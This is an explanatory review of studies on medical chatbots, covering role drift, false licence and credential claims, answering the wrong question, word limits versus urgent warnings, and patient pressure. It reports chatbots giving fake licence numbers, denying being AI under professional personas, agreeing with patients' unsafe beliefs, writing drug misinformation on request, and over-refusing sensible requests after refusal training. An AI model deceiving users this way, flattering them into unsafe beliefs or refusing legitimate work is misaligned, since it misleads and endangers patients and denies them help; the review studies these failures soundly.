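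Other tests check whether unexpected messages make the model drop its role. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) presents 164 test cases for a simulated counselling client. In one version, the client is a mother who thinks her son smokes marijuana. In 54 of the cases, the counsellor says something the client wouldn't expect, such as a rude remark or a question about the longest river in the world. If the model answers the river question with a paragraph of facts, it has probably stopped playing the mother.

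The largest count of role failures by simulated patients comes from *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well eight models explain discharge instructions to hospital patients. Llama-3.3-70B played the patients, each with an assigned personality, level of education and ability to recall their medical history. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, checked every reply. It corrected the simulated patient after a minor lapse, made the patient retry after a severe one, and stopped the session if the retries also failed.

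The checker stopped 6.3% of the 12,800 sessions because the patient had broken character, and another 0.6% reached the limit of 100 turns. Together, these failures affected 16.9% of sessions with distrustful patients and 10.0% with anxious ones, but only 2% to 3% with the other three personalities. The share of sessions with at least one lapse must be higher, because these figures leave out most of the lapses that the checker corrected.

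The 16.9% figure may overstate the problem with distrustful patients. The checker could stop a session for uncooperative behaviour, but a distrustful patient is supposed to be uncooperative, so some of these patients may have been playing their part well. The figure also combines every kind of lapse, so it doesn't show how often the patient began to talk like a doctor.

The same simulated patients failed to complete 4.3% of sessions when MedGemma-27B explained the instructions and 13.5% when the much smaller MedGemma-4B did. Jang and colleagues attribute the stopped sessions to the simulated patient, but this difference means the model explaining the instructions must also play a part. A confusing or repetitive partner may make it harder for a model to stay in character. If so, a simulated patient that works well in tests with experienced teachers could still fall out of character with a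 first-year student.

### Drifting into a therapist's role

Some models take on a professional role that nobody assigned to them. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 simulated patients who sought emotional support from three models for up to 20 turns. A judge ended each conversation at the first breach of that patient's criteria. Breaches included promising that everything would be fine, acting as the patient's therapist or case manager, and agreeing with harmful beliefs.

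One simulated patient was a 29-year-old father who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the healthcare system. He pressed Gemini 2.5 Flash to become his private sponsor, the person who supports someone through recovery from addiction. The model agreed to strict nightly check-ins and promised to keep them confidential.

Each model went through the conversations twice. In one version, the patient followed a fixed script that became steadily more demanding. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness.

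| Model | Conversations with a breach, fixed script | Average turn of first breach, fixed script | Average turn of first breach, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 8.69 | 4.02 |

The average breach rate was 87.3% with the fixed script and 88% with the adaptive patients. In about half of the breaches, the chatbot expressed false certainty, such as by guaranteeing that nothing bad would happen. In 20.5%, it took on a professional role.

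The models never saw the criteria, so these figures don't measure failures to follow instructions. The criteria describe what a careful therapist would avoid. An operator could reasonably turn them into instructions, but the test doesn't show how often the models would follow them.

With the fixed script, the risk of a breach rose over time. If the risk had been constant and added up to 87% over 20 turns, the average first breach would have come at about turn 7, but the observed average was 9.21. The script also became more demanding over time, so this rise doesn't show that models forget their limits as a conversation gets longer. The adaptive patients got their first breach at turn 4.64 on average, so pressure seems to matter more than length. A comparison with patients who chatted for 15 turns before making the same demands would separate the effects of pressure and length.

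Consumer groups saw a similar pattern on Character.AI, a site where users create characters and chat with them. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the site's therapy characters. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which helped to produce the report, safeguards weakened over longer conversations. Two characters eventually supported the user in coming off antidepressants and supplied personalized plans for reducing the dose. Five characters are too few to estimate how often this happens, but these were commercial products that anyone could use.

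### Chatbots that claim a licence

Some chatbots claim to be licensed clinicians. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, asked several popular companion and role-playing chatbots for a diagnosis. Characters on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. In a conversation with 404 Media, a technology news site, a therapist character on Instagram claimed to have a doctorate, a professional certification and over ten years of experience, and gave a licence number.

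Whether a character breaks an instruction by claiming to be a doctor depends on who wrote the character and what they asked for. Spotlight PA's reporter chose a ready-made character where possible and otherwise typed a description that would produce a doctor. A character created from such a description is following it when it claims to be a doctor, though the description may not have mentioned a licence. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* covers the state's case against the company behind Character.AI. It reports that an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and found a character whose description already falsely called it a doctor of psychiatry.

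General assistants seem less likely to claim to be licensed. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not do so under the same circumstances, according to the version of Spotlight PA's report in Insurance Journal (2026). They can still make the claim if a user steers them into a doctor's role, as the security company Mindgard found with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

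The best measurements come from *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025), which used system prompts to tell 16 open models that they were, for example, a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. Each model then answered four questions about its expertise, such as how it had acquired its knowledge. A model judge checked whether each answer acknowledged that the speaker was an AI.

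The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers when they had no persona or when the prompt called them AI assistants. The average fell to 36.2% across four professional personas, with 60.1% for the financial adviser and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. As the neurosurgeon, some models described medical school and years of surgery. These answers were false but consistent with the system prompt, so a measure of nonadherence would count them as successes.

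In the neurosurgeon results, the chatbots also became more honest about being an AI as the conversation went on. Only 3.8% of answers to the first question acknowledged it, far below the average for all four questions. The increase may have less to do with the conversation's length than with the content of the later questions, one of which was about the model's limitations.

In a separate run, Diep varied the neurosurgeon prompt. With the original wording, the models acknowledged being an AI in 22.7% of answers. Telling them to prioritise honesty raised this only to 26.2%, and telling them they were role-playing lowered it to 12.4%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The remaining third of answers didn't necessarily break the new instruction, because the questions never directly asked whether the speaker was an AI.

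## When do chatbots answer the wrong question?

Chatbots answer the wrong question when they guess at something the patient left unclear or answer a question that rests on a mistake. Answers unrelated to the question are rare. In a 2026 test using questions that doctors had declined to answer as asked, five models gave the requested information 60% to 80% of the time. Users contribute to these failures by leaving out details, though they often can't know which ones matter.

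### Five routes to the wrong target

In the table below, the exchange about drinking comes from tests in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). The exchange about the splinter follows an example in *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The other three are invented.

| Route | What the patient writes | What the chatbot answers | What went wrong |
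|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or episode | Her kidney test was abnormal in 2023. Is this year's all right? | The result is abnormal and she should see a doctor. | The answer uses the 2023 result. |
| Dropped request | Can he take his antibiotic with milk, and must he fast before Friday's blood test? | He should take it with water. | He still doesn't know whether to fast. |
| Missed negation or qualifier | Which of her tablets should she not take on the morning of her operation? | A list of the tablets to take as usual. | She asked for the opposite list. |
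| Ambiguous term silently resolved | He is 60, has stomach pain and is going to "drink and sleep". | Small sips of water are a good idea. | He may have meant alcohol. |
| Literal answer that misses the clinical intent | She is 67, takes insulin and has a red toe. How can she get a splinter out? | Steps for removing the splinter. | A doctor needs to see the toe. |

Anyone who rereads the message can catch the wrong year, the missing answer about fasting and the reversed list. Rereading doesn't settle what "drink" meant, because the message fits both meanings. The splinter instructions answer exactly what the woman asked, and only somebody who knows what a red toe can mean in diabetes would object to them. Counting code 6D faults in the scheme by Pan and colleagues wouldn't show which of these five faults a chatbot is prone to.

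### Misread rules and mixed-up cases

The largest count of misread text comes from administrative work. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as asking a US health insurer to approve a treatment, or deciding for the insurer whether to approve it. The agents worked in a simulator with 20 healthcare apps and a 1,290-document handbook of medical and insurance rules. Each of 30 combinations of model and agent software attempted 75 tasks three times. The best combination succeeded in 28.0% of its trials, and 5,886 trials failed across all combinations.

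The agent misread the text of a policy criterion in 13.2% of the failures, or about 780 trials. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from misapplying a criterion. If an insurer covers a drug only after two cheaper ones have failed, an agent that requires only one failure has misread the rule. It has misapplied the rule if it requires two but counts a drug the patient never took. Errors of medical or procedural judgement, which include misapplied rules, were more common, at 35.4% of failures.

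Misreading caused about one trial in nine to fail. The true rate may be higher, because the analysis assigns each failure only one broad cause. An agent that misread a rule and then ran out of time could be counted as a timeout. The figure can't be converted into a rate per question, because these tasks take a person 21 steps on average.

*χ-Bench* also hints at how agents might confuse one patient with another. When two of the agents worked through 25 cases in a single session instead of one case per session, their success rates fell from 20.9% and 24.4% to about 4%. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once, with different patients' details in the same running text. That would make mix-ups easy, but the paper doesn't count them. The main problem it describes is agents leaving most cases unfinished.

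Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026) counted answers about the wrong episode in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*. They work for DaNaA Data, a Korean company that is developing a chatbot to explain check-up results. Their test uses invented records that go back up to six years. Nearly all of its 120 questions combine two to four requests. One version of the chatbot picked a single request and sent it to one specialised agent. Another split the question and used an agent for each part.

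A model judge, Gemini-3.8-Flash, found a mismatched year in five of the 240 answers and called only one answer off-topic. Both figures probably understate the chatbot's errors. A program had already deleted sentences whose values didn't match the record for the stated year, so the judge found only mismatches that the program had missed. An answer that deals fully with one request but ignores another still counts as on-topic.

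### Requests that get no answer

In the check-up study, dropped requests affected a different score, which rated from 0 to 2 whether the answer covered each part of the question. The version that picked one request averaged 1.72, and the version that split the question averaged 1.91. The lower score is surprisingly high for a system that ran only about a third of the agents the questions called for. One agent's answer about blood pressure may well cover both the trend and what to do about it, or the judge may have been lenient.

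Splitting the question also made the answers about a third longer, which may explain part of the gain. Neither score measures how often an ordinary chatbot, which works from the whole message, leaves a request unanswered. MedMT-Bench comes closer because it includes messages with several requests, but its authors chose cases that models tended to fail.

A chatbot can also fail to answer the only question in a message. In an example from *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026), a patient asks GPT-5-nano which ligament is usually damaged when the shin bone slips forward. The model repeats that the report describes a long-standing problem, adds that the report mentions no recent fracture, and asks whether the patient has any questions.

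### Missed negations

Rezaei and Blanco (2025) write in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* that about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation and that language models have long had trouble with negation. They add that larger models may do better.

The medical evidence comes mostly from models that read images. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests them with multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On one set of 5,000 questions, Google's MedGemma got 82% right overall but only 43% of those with an explicit negation. Misread images could explain some of these errors. But on questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma chose a negatively worded option in 270 of its 279 wrong answers, which suggests a bias toward negative wording. LLaVA-Med, another medical model, did so in only 21% of its wrong answers.

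By contrast, the woman who asks which tablets not to take gives the model no list of options that could mislead it, and the rest of her message makes her meaning fairly plain. Researchers could measure the error directly by sending the same message with and without "not" and checking whether the answer changes.

### Questions the chatbot should have asked

Patients often leave out information a chatbot needs. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks what to take for a headache without mentioning their medical history or other medicines. Models often reply with general advice, or with several options and a string of caveats, instead of asking for the missing details. This may do no harm if a caveat covers the patient's case and the patient notices it.

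Models ask for missing information more reliably when they have a list of what they need. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (2025) reports that the chatbot failed to ask for a required value in only about 2% of queries. A missing value is obvious when a risk formula specifies its inputs, but there is no such list for a symptom like nausea.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as one from a patient who is throwing up and suspects food poisoning, and tested them on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations without a system prompt, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Most first replies also asked at least three useful questions, but a sick patient may stop reading at the advice about what to eat.

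The vomiting patient had skipped an insulin injection and might have had ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. All the models recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the insulin, so the failure was in not asking about it.

A short instruction to ask first reduced the number of these conversations from 9 to 0, but the models still didn't ask the right question. In further runs, a simulated patient disclosed facts only when asked, until it sent a scripted message about the insulin. Before that message, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. Each model had only one run per case, so these numbers are not estimates of how often models fail.

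Sometimes asking about symptoms wouldn't help, because the chatbot can't see the room. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied skin cancer patients practising how to dress a wound with help from a voice assistant operated by a researcher. The patients asked it 171 questions. Of the 160 that needed a reply, 42% couldn't be answered from the written procedure alone. For example, one patient held something up and asked, "Is this the tape?"

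Bali and colleagues then put the same questions to seven models. Even when given the full procedure and a care leaflet, the models made an error in 55% of replies on average. Few replies ignored the question. Incorrect advice was usually the most common error, but some replies also made claims the models couldn't verify, such as confirming that an unseen object was the tape. The share of each error type is approximate, because the researchers checked the model judge only on whether a reply contained any error.

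### False assumptions in the question

A patient's question can be clear but the wrong one to answer because it rests on a false assumption. Sambara and colleagues looked for such questions on a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to patients. They used GPT-5 to summarise, in one sentence each, the question the patient asked and the question the doctor answered. If the two differed, the researchers looked for a false assumption that the doctor had corrected. In one example, based on a real case, a patient asks whether to get a chest examination because a smart ring recorded a resting heart rate of 20. The doctor replies that the reading must be wrong, since the patient would be unresponsive at that rate.

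This process produced 1,103 questions from about 33,000, so doctors redirected patients in at least 3% of cases. Sambara and colleagues tested five models on 100 of those questions.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still gave what the patient asked for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

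At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 replies must have corrected a false assumption and still answered the question based on it. In a reply about a splinter, GPT-5 warned the patient not to remove it herself if the toe was getting more painful, then explained how to remove it. Of ten GPT-5 corrections examined more closely, three took up 5% or less of the reply. Telling the models which assumptions were false reduced the share of replies that answered the mistaken question, but only to 60% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Opus 4.5, so failing to notice the mistake is only part of the problem.

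The scoring is strict, since any description of how to remove the splinter counts against a model, even if the model also advises going to hospital. Because the test contains only questions that a doctor chose to redirect, it can't show whether doctors do better in general, and a model that challenged every patient's assumptions would do well on it.

Models seem to notice false assumptions more often than they used to. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), no leading model of the time corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in questions from cancer patients. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false assumptions across health, science and general knowledge, and were only 2% to 11% more accurate than other models. These tests use different questions, so their rates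 aren't directly comparable.

### What users leave out

People write very short questions. In October 2024, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues asked 300 adults to find out about breast or prostate cancer screening (*Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, 2025). In the study, listed on the German clinical trials register, they randomly assigned participants to ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat. About half also saw a one-sentence reminder to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were.

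The median prompt had seven words. Without the reminder, answers scored about 17% of the possible points on one scale of information quality and 13% on another. The reminder lengthened the average prompt by one word and improved the answers, but it explained only 4% to 5% of the variation in scores. In a companion experiment, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. Answers to their best-informed prompts scored much higher, but ChatGPT and Gemini still got less than half the points.

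Wording therefore mattered, but good wording wasn't enough. The models were already old when they were tested (the ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5), and the scales measure how well an answer presents evidence, which is only loosely related to whether it addresses the question. Wording also matters when doctors ask the questions. *Clean & Clear* (2025), which tested a chatbot based on clinical guidelines, found that differences in phrasing had a moderate effect on the answers.

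The strongest evidence on users comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used their usual sources, mostly search engines or health websites.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the whole scenario, but in only about 69% when they conversed with a participant. The participants themselves then named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the people without a chatbot did better. Only the first drop, of about 26 percentage points, can come from a misunderstood question. Much of the second, of at least 34 points, may come from how the models presented their suggestions, since they named about two conditions per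 conversation and only a third of those were right.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely and found misunderstandings by both participants and models. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never added any symptoms. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other, although neither was central to the case. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

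These models date from 2024, and better ones might interview people more skilfully. But simulated patients would be a poor way to test this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

### Who should clear up a vague question?

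One view is that a vague question has no single right reading, so a chatbot that picks a reasonable one hasn't failed. *Clean & Clear* recommends teaching doctors to phrase their questions more carefully, and Rebitschek and colleagues would teach patients to do the same. The opposing view is that patients have always been vague and that clinicians are trained to ask what they mean. Bean and colleagues expect the same skill from any chatbot for patients. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors, using only a referral letter and the patient's account, reached the finally accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

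If vague questions are the main cause, complete questions should get good answers, and teaching people to write better prompts should help a lot. The 94.9% in the study by Bean and colleagues supports the first prediction, but the same models chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, even when given every detail. The woman with the splinter wasn't vague either. She mentioned her age, her insulin and the colour of her toe. On the second prediction, the one-sentence reminder helped only a little, although proper training might do more.

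If failure to ask is the main cause, chatbots should do better when they interview the patient first, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. The instruction that Hua and colleagues tested produced more questions, but not the one about diabetes. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier work in which telling models to ask clarifying questions worsened their performance. These results show that models are poor interviewers, but patients still shouldn't be expected to do the interviewing themselves.

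The better argument for making the chatbot responsible is that patients can't do this work, because they don't always know which facts are important. The food-poisoning patient, for example, had no reason to think that insulin was relevant. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, describes someone who asked how to lower a blood test value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and untreatable. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) found that even recognising what a medical claim leaves unspecified takes expert knowledge of the subject.

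Asking the patient to clarify is often the wrong remedy, however. For the wound-care study, a medical professional helped to write reference replies to all 171 questions, using only the text that the language models had. Just four of these replies asked for clarification. Thirty-six described the object so that the patient could identify it, and five gave a test the patient could apply, such as checking that the dressing covers the whole wound. Bali and colleagues conclude that the choice between answering, describing, asking and admitting ignorance should depend on what the patient can check. A single reply could also have covered both meanings of "drink" by telling the man to avoid alcohol and take small sips of water.

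### Agreeing on what the patient asked

Markers have to agree on what the question was before they can decide whether an answer missed it. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite each patient's message as an explicit question before marking begins. In the example given to the model, "I am worried about this lump" becomes a question about possible causes and whether the lump needs urgent care. The patient may instead have wanted to know where to have it examined, and a chatbot that explained this could lose marks.

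*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads the patient's question and lists what a complete answer must include. If that model misreads the question, any chatbot that misreads it the same way will get credit for its answer.

People who score the answers can make the same kind of mistake. Rebitschek and colleagues asked participants to find out about cancer screening in general, but 18 of the 27 points on one of their two scales depended on details about mammography and the PSA blood test. Some of the low scores therefore arose because participants hadn't asked for what the markers were looking for. On the other scale, two markers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44), and a third had to settle the disagreements.

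Suppose two markers read a share $a$ of the messages in the same way. They agree on the verdict with probability $b$ when they share a reading and $c$ when they don't. Their overall agreement is

$$ab + (1-a)c.$$

Two graders checking whether a chatbot kept to a word limit always mark the same question. Suppose that, for another instruction, they mark different questions a fifth of the time. If they agree on 50% of those answers and 95% of the rest, they agree on 86% overall, which looks respectable despite the mismatch.

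Researchers can increase agreement between judges by defining in advance what to look for. In the check-up study, each question came with a list of its requests, and two model judges agreed fairly well on whether an answer had covered them (a kappa of 0.73). They agreed much less on whether the answer was useful (0.46). Sambara and colleagues had physicians write down what would count as going along with each question's false assumption. Their model judge then matched physicians on 93% of labels. But this method assumes that the doctor on Reddit was right to redirect the patient.

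Researchers would learn more by having several clinicians write down what they think the patient wanted before seeing any reply, and reporting how often the clinicians agree. When they disagree, graders could check whether the chatbot's answer is safe and useful under each interpretation, or whether the chatbot asked the patient to clarify.

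## When does a broken instruction matter, and when is breaking it right?

A broken instruction matters most when nobody notices it before a patient or clinician acts on the answer. No known study has measured how often such failures injure patients. A chatbot is right to break an instruction when obeying it would mean leaving out an urgent warning or stating something false. In tests, models often obey such instructions.

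### From a broken instruction to a harmed patient

An answer that breaks its instructions does harm only if it goes uncaught and someone relies on it. Common failures can therefore do less harm than rare ones. Suppose 5% of a clinic's 10,000 replies lack a required label and 1% contain a forbidden diagnosis. If software rejects 99% of the 500 unlabelled replies, 5 get through, whereas 90 of the 100 forbidden diagnoses get through if patients know to ignore only one in ten.

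A record system that rejects malformed output usually makes the failure visible. In MedAgentBench's simulated hospital, an invalid command ended the task. In a real hospital, this might mean a referral to a surgeon never went out, and the harm would depend on how long it took someone to notice. Software that silently discards the command is worse than software that stops with an error message, because the doctor still believes the surgeon has the referral.

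A patient who can't read the answer may ask a relative to translate it, which causes only a delay. But the clinic's patient had asked whether to take two tablets, and the English reply contains the words "metformin" and "two tablets". If she knows a little English, she could recognise those words and miss the "don't" in front of them. Text in the patient's own language carries a similar risk if it's written at a college reading level, and a language detector won't catch it.

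The intake assistant's diagnosis could delay care. A patient who reads that she is tired because her diabetes is out of control may decide to wait until Friday, when she can pay for an appointment. If the real cause is an infection, she loses those days. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes the general danger that patients who rely on authoritative-sounding advice may put off professional care or seek the wrong kind. The paper illustrates this danger but doesn't measure it.

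A summary that answers the wrong question is perhaps the hardest failure to catch. Suppose a doctor asks how a patient's kidney results have changed since she started a new drug, and the chatbot summarises her last hospital stay instead. The summary is accurate and mentions no kidney trouble. A hurried doctor could take this as reassurance and renew the prescription.

These are plausible sequences of events, not documented injuries. The incidents on record mostly show what a chatbot wrote, not what happened to a patient afterwards. For example, the Character.AI characters that wrote plans for coming off antidepressants gave them to testers. Those characters also may not have broken any instruction.

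Researchers could fill this gap by randomly assigning patients to a chatbot with or without a program that checks its replies against the instructions. They could then compare missed doses, repeated tests and delays in seeking care between the two groups, because counting broken instructions alone would not show which ones mattered.

### How often could the advice cause severe harm?

The best evidence on potential harm covers medical advice in general. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) turned questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists into 100 cases. Across these cases, it listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated every action from 1 to 9. A low rating meant recommending the action could do harm, and a high rating meant leaving it out could. A possible harm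 counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

The latest version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed.

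Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than giving no advice. Omissions alone could cause severe harm in at most that 37%, because the remaining cases included no action that all three doctors rated as severely harmful to omit. If about four fifths of the worst system's severe cases involved omissions, then for every 100 cases, it left out something vital in roughly 20 of the 37 where this was possible.

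NOHARM does not count instruction failures separately from other errors. If a model fails to suggest a vital blood test that no instruction mentioned, it has made a medical error but broken no instruction. But some omissions probably did break one. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, which Wu and colleagues note that both models and doctors tended to leave out even when the prompt explicitly asked for complete advice.

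The figures also measure the harm that could come to a patient if the doctor treated the advice as complete. The grading program often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and a doctor might well have supplied it. When 101 doctors worked on the same cases, those with access to an AI assistant wrote better plans than those without, though they often left out good suggestions from the assistant.

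*IatroBench* (2026), a test designed to look for omissions, found a similar pattern in six models. On its scale, average harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while average harm from bad advice was at most 0.61. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of 222 patient questions, in which 5% to 13% of replies were unsafe, depending on the model. Those models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, and the figures again combine every kind of error.

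If the worst errors are usually omissions, there is more reason to question an instruction to be brief than most other instructions. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because the clinical tools already had carefully written system prompts.

### An emergency warning and a 50-word limit

Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers questions from patients who have gone home after a knee replacement. Its system prompt limits each reply to 50 words and requires it to answer every question. A patient asks whether she can shower, how long to ice her knee and whether she can stop using crutches. She adds that her calf has been sore since yesterday. A sore calf after this operation can be a sign of a blood clot, which can travel to her lungs and kill her.

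The chatbot could send this reply:

> You can shower once the wound is dry and sealed; pat it dry afterwards. Ice the knee for 15 minutes at a time, with a cloth between the ice and your skin. Keep using both crutches until your physiotherapist has watched you walk and says you can manage with one.

It has exactly 50 words and answers all three questions, so it follows both instructions. It also ignores the only thing in her message that could kill her. A proper warning takes another 24 words:

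> Your sore calf could mean a blood clot, so phone the ward now. If you become breathless or have chest pain, call an ambulance.

Adding the warning at the end brings the reply to 74 words. This is better than no warning, unless the hospital's software cuts every message off at 50 words. In that case the patient would see the advice on showers, ice and crutches but not the warning.

The chatbot could instead begin with the warning and shorten the rest: "You can shower once the wound is sealed. Ice the knee for 15 minutes at a time. Keep using both crutches." Including the warning, the reply is 45 words long. The limit seemed to leave no room for the warning only because the first draft used all 50 words on less important matters.

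The conflict becomes real if the hospital also requires a 14-word notice saying that AI wrote the message and giving the ward's phone number. The table compares the options.

| Reply | Words | Where the warning comes | Instruction broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 50 | Nowhere | None |
| Full answers, warning | 74 | Last | Word limit |
| Warning, short answers | 45 | First | None, if no notice is required |
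| Warning, short answers, notice | 59 | First | Word limit |
| Warning, shower advice, notice | 46 | First | Answer every question |

If the chatbot includes the notice, it must either exceed the word limit by nine words or leave out the advice on ice and crutches. Exceeding the limit is better if a person reads the message as written, but not if software might cut or reject a message that is too long. Leaving out the advice does little harm, because the patient can ask about crutches when she phones.

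Pan and colleagues exempt unsafe or impossible instructions, so a model may qualify its reply, for example by listing several possibilities when a user demands a single cause without giving enough context. The 59-word reply should be exempt, and nine extra words would normally pass anyway. The 74-word reply has a weaker case if the hospital requires no notice, since the 45-word reply shows that the model could have obeyed safely. The 50-word reply would satisfy Pan and colleagues' instruction judge, but their safety judge has a code for failing to address a warning sign.

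Their scheme treats corrections similarly. A model that corrects a user's mistaken medical fact hasn't distorted the prompt, provided it states or implies the medical basis. In both cases, the user can see that the model departed from the request and why. Silent departures are harder to defend. If a chatbot leaves out a requested dose without saying so because the dose might be dangerous, the patient may look it up elsewhere.

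Even if the hospital's chatbot were banned from diagnosing, it could still warn the patient that a sore calf after this operation needs checking today, without mentioning a blood clot. The patient needs to know where to go and how soon, and can hear the likely cause from a doctor.

Operators can avoid much of this conflict by reserving space for warnings. *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* (Lanter, Masel and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 20 questions typical of patients recovering from orthopaedic surgery. The prompt allowed at most five sentences, in a fixed order: an acknowledgement, the answer, what to do, warning signs and reassurance. Reviewers flagged harmful content in no more than 3.8% of their ratings of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, but in 22.5% of their ratings of Apertus, an open Swiss model. All four had the same limit, so the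 limit alone can't explain the harmful answers.

Lanter and colleagues acknowledge that the length limit may have made the answers less complete. They didn't test a longer version, so the size of any loss is unknown. They also put the warning signs fourth, where they would be lost if the message were cut off.

### Requests for false statements

Some instructions are wrong to follow. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write misinformation about drugs. The requests treated the brand name and generic name of one drug as two different drugs. A patient might do the same by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. When tested directly, the models could match such names almost perfectly.

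Even so, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most, at 21. A count of broken instructions would give the three OpenAI models a perfect score.

Much of the problem went away when the prompt allowed the models to refuse. GPT-4o then rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When the prompt also told them to recall information about the drugs, each rejected 47 and gave the correct reason. The models evidently had the information they needed to object but rarely used it unless the prompt allowed them to refuse. All five models are now old, and newer ones may object more readily.

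Training models to refuse can make them refuse too much. After training on 300 illogical requests, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 test requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. But it carried out only 15 of 20 sensible requests, and Llama 3 8B, trained the same way, carried out 12 of the 20. Chen and colleagues regard this balance as acceptable because the models explained each refusal, though a nurse with a legitimate request might disagree. Twenty requests are also too few to estimate the rate of wrongful refusals precisely.

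The main argument against letting models depart freely from instructions is that a model that overrides an instruction whenever it predicts harm will sometimes be wrong, and the operator can't plan around its mistakes. This argument is strongest for instructions that do little harm when obeyed, such as to write three bullets instead of four. It is much weaker when obeying would require a false statement, because the operator is very unlikely to have wanted one.

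### Giving in to a patient

Patients may also press a chatbot over several messages to agree with them. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 scripts in which a patient states an unsafe belief in the first message, for example about taking several products that all contain acetaminophen, and argues for it in the next four. The researchers ran every script on 20 models, with four prompts each, and a model judge marked each reply as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The table gives the average share of replies that agreed with the unsafe belief.

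| Message | What the patient does | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the belief or asserts it | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The lower figure for the third message was hardly a recovery, since 46.3% of the replies to it were ambiguous. The most resistant model, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed in 21.9% of its replies, but at least once in half of its conversations.

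Only the fifth message is plainly an instruction, and a model that agrees with the patient is obeying it. If the system prompt requires safe advice, the model can't satisfy both the operator and the patient, and it should follow the operator's instruction. Explicit instructions against simply agreeing with the patient reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% of replies to 43.9%, but 77.8% of conversations still contained at least one unsafe reply.

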